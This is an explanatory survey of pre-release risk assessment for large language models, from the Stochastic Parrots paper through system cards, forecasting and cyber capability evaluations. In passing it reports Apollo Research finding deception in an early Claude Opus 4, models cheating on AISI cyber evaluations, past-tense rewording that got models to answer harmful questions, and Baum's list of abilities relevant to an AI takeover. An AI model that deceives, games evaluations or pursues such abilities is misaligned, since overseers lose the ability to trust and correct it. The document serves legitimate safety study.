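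OpenAI also published a model card, a short document on the model's uses and limits. In February 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, still listed larger sets of bias tests before deployment as one possible improvement.

A month before that, Google researchers had published Switch-C with much less attention to harm. Fedus and colleagues list six directions for future work, including more stable training and experts of different sizes, but they do not mention harm there or in their discussion or conclusion. Yet the training text alone raised a question about harm, because according to Bender and colleagues, its compilers had discarded every web page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. That removes pornography, but also a good deal of what gay and transgender people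 write about themselves.

### *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*

Bender, Gebru and colleagues published their paper in March 2021, two months after Switch-C. They surveyed existing research, without running new experiments, and argued that larger models bring new kinds of risk because developers train them on more text than anyone can examine and then use them in more places.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses environmental harm. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Another estimate put the computing cost of a 0.1-point gain on a standard translation score at about $150,000. The paper also asks whether the people harmed by climate change benefit from these models. Rising seas may put most of the Maldives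 under water by 2100, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The second concern in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is bias from web text. The paper argues that even a huge collection of text can fail to represent everyone, because each step of collecting it favours people who are already over-represented. OpenAI assembled GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. A model also preserves the attitudes of the time when its text was written, which the paper calls "value-lock". Testing catches only part of this bias, because software that scores text for toxicity tends to give higher scores to sentences that merely mention certain minorities, and testers have to know in advance which groups to ask about.

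"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the problem of a dataset that was never documented and is now too large to document. Without documentation, people harmed by a model have little chance of tracing the cause.

The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to a further harm, misplaced trust in fluent text. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together forms of words according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. People expect fluent sentences to come from someone who means something, so they supply a meaning themselves. In the paper's example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated the "good morning" he had posted on Facebook as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent,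 so nothing in it suggested a mistake.

Fluent text is also useful to people who don't care whether it is true. Researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and an extremist group could fill a message board with such text to make recruits feel that many people shared their views. Finally, models memorise some of their training text. Researchers had extracted personal information from one model and found that larger models were more vulnerable to such extraction than smaller ones.

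The remedies Bender and colleagues propose mostly come before training. They say a developer should set a budget for documentation and collect only as much text as that budget covers. Documenting every page would have severely limited the size of training sets. GPT-2's training text came from 8 million web pages, and one full-time employee would need about 67 years to look through them at a minute per page. A team could instead describe a sample of the pages, or the websites they came from, so how far the rule restricts size depends on what counts as documentation, which the paper leaves to existing documentation frameworks.

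They also recommend pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to find the cause. A third recommendation is to identify everyone the model might affect, including people who will never use it, and to work out with them what they value. They argue that all this should happen early, because researchers already committed to an idea are less likely to change course when they see evidence of harm. This is probably the paper's most durable point, but also the one developers have found easiest to ignore, since nearly every assessment described here began after training.

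#### The dispute at Google

Most people heard about the paper from the news before they could read it. Bender gave the following timeline in a 2022 lecture. Google approved the paper internally before it was submitted to the conference in October 2020. In late November, the company asked Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, either to retract the paper or to remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked what exactly the objection was, and was fired on December 2. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, on February 19, 2021. The published byline omits three Google employees who contributed and lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

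Google's account was different. Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research, said that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that the company had accepted a resignation. He also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google said it dismissed Mitchell for moving confidential files out of the company. Both sides agree that Google, while developing large models, asked its own employees to withdraw a critical study of them, and this is the fact that matters most for risk assessment.

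#### Replies to the paper

Dean's objection about efficiency had some substance. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), a mostly Google team that included Dean, recalculated the 284-tonne estimate from the company's own records and got 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than the estimate assumed, and the search had used a much smaller model. This removes the most striking number from the paper Dean had criticised, but the concern remains because training compute has kept growing.

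After reading a draft of the paper, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg argued in January 2021 that size isn't the problem, because most of the harms the paper describes would also come from smaller models. Goldberg also thought that the paper took political positions without presenting them as such or mentioning the alternatives. The first point seems partly right. A small model trained on Reddit would be biased too, but larger models memorise more, and their training text is harder to document.

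Others disputed the comparison of language models to parrots. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. In this small case, learning to predict sequences had produced something like a model of what the sequences described.

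The disagreement over whether models understand language affects which risks an assessor looks for. Doubting that they do helped Bender and colleagues see how easily people would over-trust fluent text, but it may also have led them to expect too little of the models. They mention users who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", but their example is advice on avoiding tax. They have no category for models that are good at something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, and the longest assessments today devote much of their space to such abilities.

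Some developers took up the paper's concerns quickly. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring* (2021), on the large Korean model HyperCLOVA, cited the earlier paper and accepted that scaling up inevitably increases energy use, though it suggested more efficient hardware as the remedy. In the 2022 lecture, Bender said that documentation had become more common and people were more aware of the risks, though she qualified both points. She also said that the development of large models had not slowed down.

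### Gopher, Galactica and GPT-4

DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, at the end of 2020 and first published on it in December 2021, alongside a separate study of the risks. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas, from discrimination and leaked information to over-reliance on chatbots and the effects of automation on jobs. This was far more than had been assessed for any earlier release. DeepMind's tests of Gopher itself covered much less, mainly toxic language and bias. They found that larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text. DeepMind never offered Gopher to the public, so the assessment was complete before anyone outside could be harmed. It is hard to say whether the assessment was the reason DeepMind withheld the model.

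Meta's Galactica shows that a developer can test for several risks and still be unprepared for the most important one. Meta launched the model with a public demonstration in November 2022 as an assistant for scientists. Its researchers had tested it for stereotypes, toxicity and the repetition of common falsehoods, and it did better than comparable models. They also warned that it could make things up. Users soon got it to invent references and write authoritative-sounding articles on subjects such as the history of bears in space, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Because the product was meant to summarise science, the obvious risk to test with realistic requests was that it would confidently make things up. Taking down the demonstration did not affect access to the model's parameters, which researchers could already download.

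OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, with a blog post and a list of known limitations. It had finished training the successor, GPT-4, in August 2022 and was already testing it. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, after roughly six months of safety work. Few later releases had as long. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found that it could not do so effectively. However, the nonprofit had access only to early versions and could not fine-tune them.

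OpenAI described this work in a system card of about 60 pages, much longer than GPT-3's model card. The findings affected the model more than the decision to release it. For example, after testers obtained instructions for making dangerous chemicals, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests. Some of the public had access to the model before OpenAI published the system card, because Microsoft had been running a version in its Bing search engine since February.

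The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, noted in 2023 that OpenAI would not explain how it had assembled GPT-4's training data. Outsiders therefore knew less than before about what had gone into the model, though much more about how it would respond to provocative prompts. Bender and colleagues had asked first for information about training data.

### Closed and open-weight models since 2024

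Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) is 120 pages long, twice the length of GPT-4's. It covers harmful requests, child safety, political bias, hidden instructions that hijack the model, deception, cheating on tasks, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also has a chapter on whether the model might have welfare. Because the tests left doubt about whether Opus 4 could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deception in an early version that it advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic trained the model further.

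A longer assessment can still be inconclusive. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

The developers of the large open-weight sparse models have published much less. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) describes its design and training in unusual detail but contains no tests of misuse or dangerous abilities. Its one safety score measures how well the model judges other models' answers. DeepSeek released the parameters of R1 in January 2025 with hardly any more safety testing reported. A proper set of safety tests appeared that September, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. In it,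 DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with a filter that the company runs on its servers. By then people had been downloading the model for eight months, and anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the filter out.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, included a short safety section in its July 2025 report. Its staff used software to generate harmful requests, some disguised in code or spread over several messages, and compared how often Kimi K2 and other open-weight models responded safely. These tests measured whether the model refuses, but didn't assess what it could do if it complied. Testing what it could do is more useful for an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away.

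There is no technical reason for such a thin assessment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) is also a sparse open-weight model. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and then tested it. The altered copy stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, which supported the decision to release the model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI has more money and staff than Moonshot AI and had already built such tests for its closed models, but a less wealthy developer's model can do just as much damage.

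Pre-release assessments have covered more risks since 2018. The best have gone from covering nothing, to bias and fake news, to a long list that includes weapons, cyberattacks and deception by the model itself. Developers have improved very unevenly, and some of the least assessed models cannot be withdrawn. The record also includes only what developers published. Google may have examined BERT privately, and DeepSeek may have tested R1 before January 2025, but users deciding whether to trust either model could not have known.

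| Release | Risk assessment the developer published | Evident effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (October 2018) | None | None |
| GPT-2 (February to November 2019) | Misuse monitoring, detection, bias tests and four outside partnerships | Full model delayed by nine months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Misuse analysis and preliminary bias tests | Access only through OpenAI's servers, partly for safety |
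| Switch-C (January 2021) | No harms in the discussion, future work or conclusion | None |
| Gopher (December 2021) | List of 21 risks; tests mainly of toxicity and bias | Never offered to the public; role of the assessment unclear |
| Galactica (November 2022) | Tests of stereotypes, toxicity and common falsehoods | None before launch; demonstration withdrawn after three days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months of work, with over 50 outside experts | More training to refuse harmful requests |
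| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | No tests of misuse or dangerous abilities | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Very little at release; safety tests published in September 2025 | None evident |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 120-page system card, shared with Claude Sonnet 4 | Further training and stricter safeguards |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Short section of automated refusal tests | None evident |
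| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Tests of a copy deliberately trained for harmful uses | Supported the decision to publish |

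## Identifying the risks before a model is trained

Testers mostly find harms that someone has already thought of, so an assessment has to begin with a list of what could go wrong. The best time to write that list is before training, when the developer can still change the data or the size of the model, or decide not to build it. Because there is no model to examine at that point, assessors can start from general catalogues of harm, adapt the methods that engineers use for nuclear plants, or extrapolate from smaller models.

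### Taxonomies of harm

A taxonomy sorts possible harms into categories, which an assessor can go through like a checklist. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the most widely used taxonomies in 2021. It takes very little effort to apply, doesn't require a finished model, and helps engineers consider harms outside their field, such as fraud or lost jobs.

A taxonomy gives no probabilities, though. An entry for fraud doesn't show whether the next model will make fraud slightly easier or ten times easier. A harm without a category can also be misclassified. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues sorted risks that developers had reported. They first used a later version of the DeepMind taxonomy, which had no category for a model performing its task poorly. Many such failures were classified under "representation and toxicity", which grew to over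 62% of the total. When they used a version with an added category for failures and limitations, the share for discrimination and toxicity was 44%.

### How the lists compare with recorded harm

Rao and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the risks people write down with the harms that later occur. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. Of these sections, 52,983 still contained the blank template asking the developer to fill in the risks. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with original text.

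They used GPT-4o to extract the risks from these cards, and in a sample of 50 it agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. After merging similar entries, they had 2,863 distinct risks. They took the researchers' view from the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. They took actual harms from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

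The table shows the share of each source that fell into each category. For this comparison, Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions on model cards. The researchers' figure in the first row is the remainder after subtracting the other categories.

| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
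| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on what they could see while building a model, such as biased training data or texts too long for it to process. Researchers gave more space to effects on society. Both groups paid less attention to malicious use and misinformation than the incidents justify. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook such harms because these depend on how other people use a model.

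Developers' neglect is obvious, but researchers' 17% for malicious use is not far below the 22% in the incident database. The database is also an imperfect standard. Journalists notice a scam more easily than a slow change in the job market, and the database leaves out catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Some incidents have little to do with language models, such as the warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray. The model cards come from one website, so the study can't show what large companies list in their internal records.

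Still, the study found that many entries on the cards were too vague to act on, a weakness any developer could correct. One card for a video-generation model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to fraud, fake dating profiles or political propaganda, each of which calls for a different test. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry state at least the situation in which the harm might occur.

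### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in other industries go further and estimate how likely each path to disaster is. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. If a cooling pump fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup independently fails just as often, both will fail together about once in a million uses. Engineers combine many such estimates to see where an extra safety measure would help most.

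*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this arithmetic doesn't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can't divide a language model into parts that each have a known or modelled failure rate, as they can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour after the assessment, and a model may find ways of meeting its objective that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

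Their adapted method begins with what the AI system can do, what it knows, and what it has access to. Assessors trace how each of these features could lead to harm, and also work backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide. For instance, an assessor might put the yearly chance of one kind of attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Assessors write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

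Broad bands are sensible where no accident statistics exist, and the written assumptions let sceptics dispute specific claims. But many of the numbers come from judgement, and a report card can make them look better founded than they are. The method also can't assign a probability to a path that nobody has imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge such "unknown unknowns" and recommend repeated assessment and a generous safety margin.

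An assessor can also start from a single catastrophe and ask which abilities it would require. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) does this for the most extreme case, in which AI systems take control of the world with disastrous results. Baum draws six relevant abilities from earlier theoretical work: improving one's own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and doing economically productive work. A seventh condition is that the system has dangerous goals. Baum's simplified model calculates the risk by multiplying two probabilities, one that depends on the six abilities and one that depends on the goals.

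Baum did not fill in the numbers, because the theory was too uncertain, but judged that the models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might need. Baum recommended watching for changes in these characteristics and regulating more aggressively if warning signs appeared. The judgment about current models needs regular revision, because time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours since GPT-4, one of the models that prompted the concern. The list of abilities is more durable, because an assessor can use it for a model that doesn't exist yet. However, Baum kept the descriptions short, partly because a detailed list could guide someone who wanted to build a dangerous system.

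### Why developers build models whose risks they cannot list

Scaling laws let a developer forecast a model's average error from smaller models, but not the particular abilities that an assessor needs to know about. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, built an argument on this mismatch:

1. General performance improves predictably with scale. If a developer increases the model's size, data and compute in the right proportions, it can calculate how far the loss will fall, and a lower loss usually means better average performance across many tasks.
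2. Particular abilities can appear abruptly, and it is not clear when or why.
3. People can ask a model about anything, so an ability may remain unknown until somebody happens to make the right request.
4. The answers are open-ended too. Even with a given model and topic, it is hard to know in advance what the model will write.

The first premise makes a larger model look like a safe investment, because the developer can compare a predictable improvement with a known cost. The other three mean that the developer cannot say what harm the model will be able to do. Together, the four premises imply that companies will commit large sums to models whose risks they cannot list.

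Premises 1 and 2 are compatible because any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model can produce, so the model's score on that task can jump while its average performance improves smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season.

Their clearest example of a jump is adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the one with 280 billion scored 60%. A set of Google models that write programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but when the size then roughly doubled, the share of programs that solved a given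 problem rose from 6% to 13%.

To illustrate the third premise, Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any subject, so the game gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities.

The researchers also tested whether language models could predict which defendants would commit another crime, a use they think nobody should adopt. They gave the models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Larger models predicted more accurately and approached the accuracy of COMPAS, an algorithm designed for the purpose. But they also became more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants. Nobody had trained these models to assess defendants, so a developer listing their risks could easily have left this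 one out.

#### The objection about metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. In addition, a model normally gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Applied to the addition results, this formula gives:

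| GPT-3 model | Whole answers right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | under 1% | under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The right-hand column shows a fairly steady climb rather than a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's scores improved smoothly. They also found that more than 90% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

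This considerably weakens the second premise. A developer that knows which ability it is worried about, and can measure it finely enough, may be able to predict it from smaller models. But an all-or-nothing score is often the right way to judge harm. A cyberattack that is 93% correct may not work at all, so gradual improvement in the model can still produce a sudden increase in danger.

The third and fourth premises don't depend on sudden jumps in ability. Accuracy at predicting reoffending rose gradually with model size, but the ability would still have surprised anyone who hadn't thought to test for it. So a weaker version of the argument still holds. Developers can sometimes forecast an ability they have already listed, but scaling laws won't help them find the abilities they left off the list. Changes in training make even the listed abilities harder to forecast. A forecast based on model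 size alone would have missed the improvement from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer may know which behaviour to look for and still miss it in testing because it is rare. A test might use a thousand requests, while a popular model handles billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for estimating what a small test will miss.

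The method uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to one fixed request shows the behaviour in question. Models generate words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and comply once. In an ordinary test, an evaluator sends the request once, gets a refusal and records a pass. Measuring the elicitation probability distinguishes a request that almost never works from one that works occasionally.

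Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only the most dangerous 1 in n requests reach. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They estimate c and k from the ten highest values in the test and then extend the line to a larger n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 in 100 each have at least a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, the probability has risen from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the top 1 in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer one time in 100, and the top 1 in 100,000 will produce one one time in ten. The test would probably have produced no harmful answers.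 Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down.

A failure that is unlikely on any one request can also become likely over many requests. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

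To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They made predictions from small samples and compared them with the full results. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. Forecasts of the single most dangerous request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

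Most of these checks measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other useful answers the model could give. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers repeatedly and looked for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also tried it on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method, though answers to such questions may not reflect how a model would act.

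The tests extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the original sample, whereas going from a thousand requests to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but lacked the resources to check.

The forecasts would fail if the mix of requests in real use differed from the mix in the test, and it changes as attackers reword refused requests and ordinary users find new uses. If all the test requests were in the present tense, for example, the fitted line would not account for the past-tense rewording that got models to answer harmful questions. The fit also depends on only ten values, so an unlucky sample can distort it, and a small sample may omit the most dangerous kinds of request. Measuring these probabilities requires running the model, so the method is useful between training and release, which is too late to inform the decision to train.

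### How well people have forecast AI progress

Before training, a developer must rely on forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, and those forecasts have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions made in 2022 by experts and by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One of those outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025 and to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%.

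In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same problem in more recent forecasts. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were among the more bullish, but Todd predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September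 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly everything may be improving quickly.

Not every forecast has been too cautious. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of extremely fast progress and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close. The one clear miss among those scores was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, which matters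 a great deal for safety. Forecasters underestimated that result by 20 percentage points. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters in the same survey also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

#### From a low forecast to a missing risk

Assessors decide which risks to list based on what they expect a model to be able to do, so underestimating its abilities leaves gaps in the list. If they think models won't be much help with virology before 2030, a virology test seems like a poor use of this year's budget. Nobody then recruits virologists to set a human baseline or decides what score would be dangerous. If models gain this ability sooner than expected, the developer may release one without checking for it.

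The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to take until after 2030, but because the test already existed, people could discover that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, a plan based on 0.3% would have allowed for only a fifth of the risk.

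Forecasters can also overestimate what novices can do with a model's help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to building a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete three core tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

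Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. A list with a single entry for "biological weapons" hides this difference. Separate entries for giving expert advice and for enabling a novice to do the work would let a developer plan a test for each. Enabling novices still belongs on the list, because the trial used models from mid-2025. Forecasters expect the novices' success rate to rise only to 7% in 2026 and 11% by 2030, but given their record on AI progress, a developer shouldn't treat those figures as upper limits.

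## Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities

Forecasts of AI progress have been so unreliable that developers find out most of what a model can do by testing it after training. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given task, such as breaking into a computer network. Governments run these tests too. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. One of its tests, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, illustrates how an evaluation works and where it can go wrong.

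### The steps of a capability evaluation

An evaluator first chooses a threat, meaning who might use the model to do what. In The Last Ones, for example, an attacker with a foothold in a small company's network tries to steal data from a protected database. The evaluator may choose a threat because it is easy to test and neglect one that matters more. It would also be a mistake for a developer to skip testing for hacking because it never trained its model to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's finding that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work.

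The evaluator then builds tasks that represent the threat. The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden "flag". They are easy to score, but each one tests an isolated skill. A longer test, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across several machines, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and working out how unfamiliar software functions. It is still easier than many real attacks because the designers planted a route for the model to find and no security staff are watching. A model could therefore succeed with methods that a well-run company would notice within minutes.

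To interpret the results, the evaluator needs to know how people would perform. The institute estimates that The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours, but this could be far off. Competitions already provide human results for comparison. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, mentions an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. That is impressive, but doing well in a competition is different from stealing from a real company.

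If the threat is a person using a model for help, tests should compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. In the trial of novices attempting virus-related laboratory work, few of those with language models succeeded, and those with only the internet did slightly better. Without the internet-only group, the few successes with language models might have looked alarming.

Evaluators next try to bring out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. If they make only a half-hearted effort, a dangerous model can get the same score as a harmless one. They switch off safeguards that would make the model refuse, give it suitable tools, and let it try several times with plenty of computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that in The Last Ones, the model worked through a standard agent program with hacking tools and could use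 up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Even a limit of 100 million tokens may be too low to show everything a model can do in a test. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests in April 2026 in which a new Anthropic model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its findings, adds that raising such limits changes how quickly the most capable models appear to be improving. Two evaluators who set different limits could therefore test the same models and disagree about the pace of progress.

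Evaluators can measure how many steps of an attack a model completes or how often it finishes the whole attack. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Complete attacks are the better measure of immediate danger, because an attacker who gets only halfway to the database steals nothing. The average number of steps is more useful as an early warning, because every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero if only complete attacks counted.

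A model can also get credit for an ability it doesn't have. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators can catch cheating by reading the record of what the model did, but an attempt that runs to many millions of tokens is far too long for anyone to read closely. The institute has released software to help. Using another model to grade answers is risky when grading requires judgement. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

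Finally, the evaluator has to infer the risk from the score. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. The institute was also careful in interpreting the model's failure to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer network, so the result was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

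### What a clean result proves about rare failures

Some tests look for failures, for example whether a model ever gives a harmful answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 requests and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the n requests are independent trials, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails 1 time in 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result less likely, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials.

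After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on a model's failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, which still allows 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million uses, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester could reach 3,000 trials by sending 100 different requests 30 times each. But if the model's answer depends almost entirely on the request, the repeats add very little information, and the effective number of trials is closer to 100. The limit on the failure rate would then be about 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million uses.

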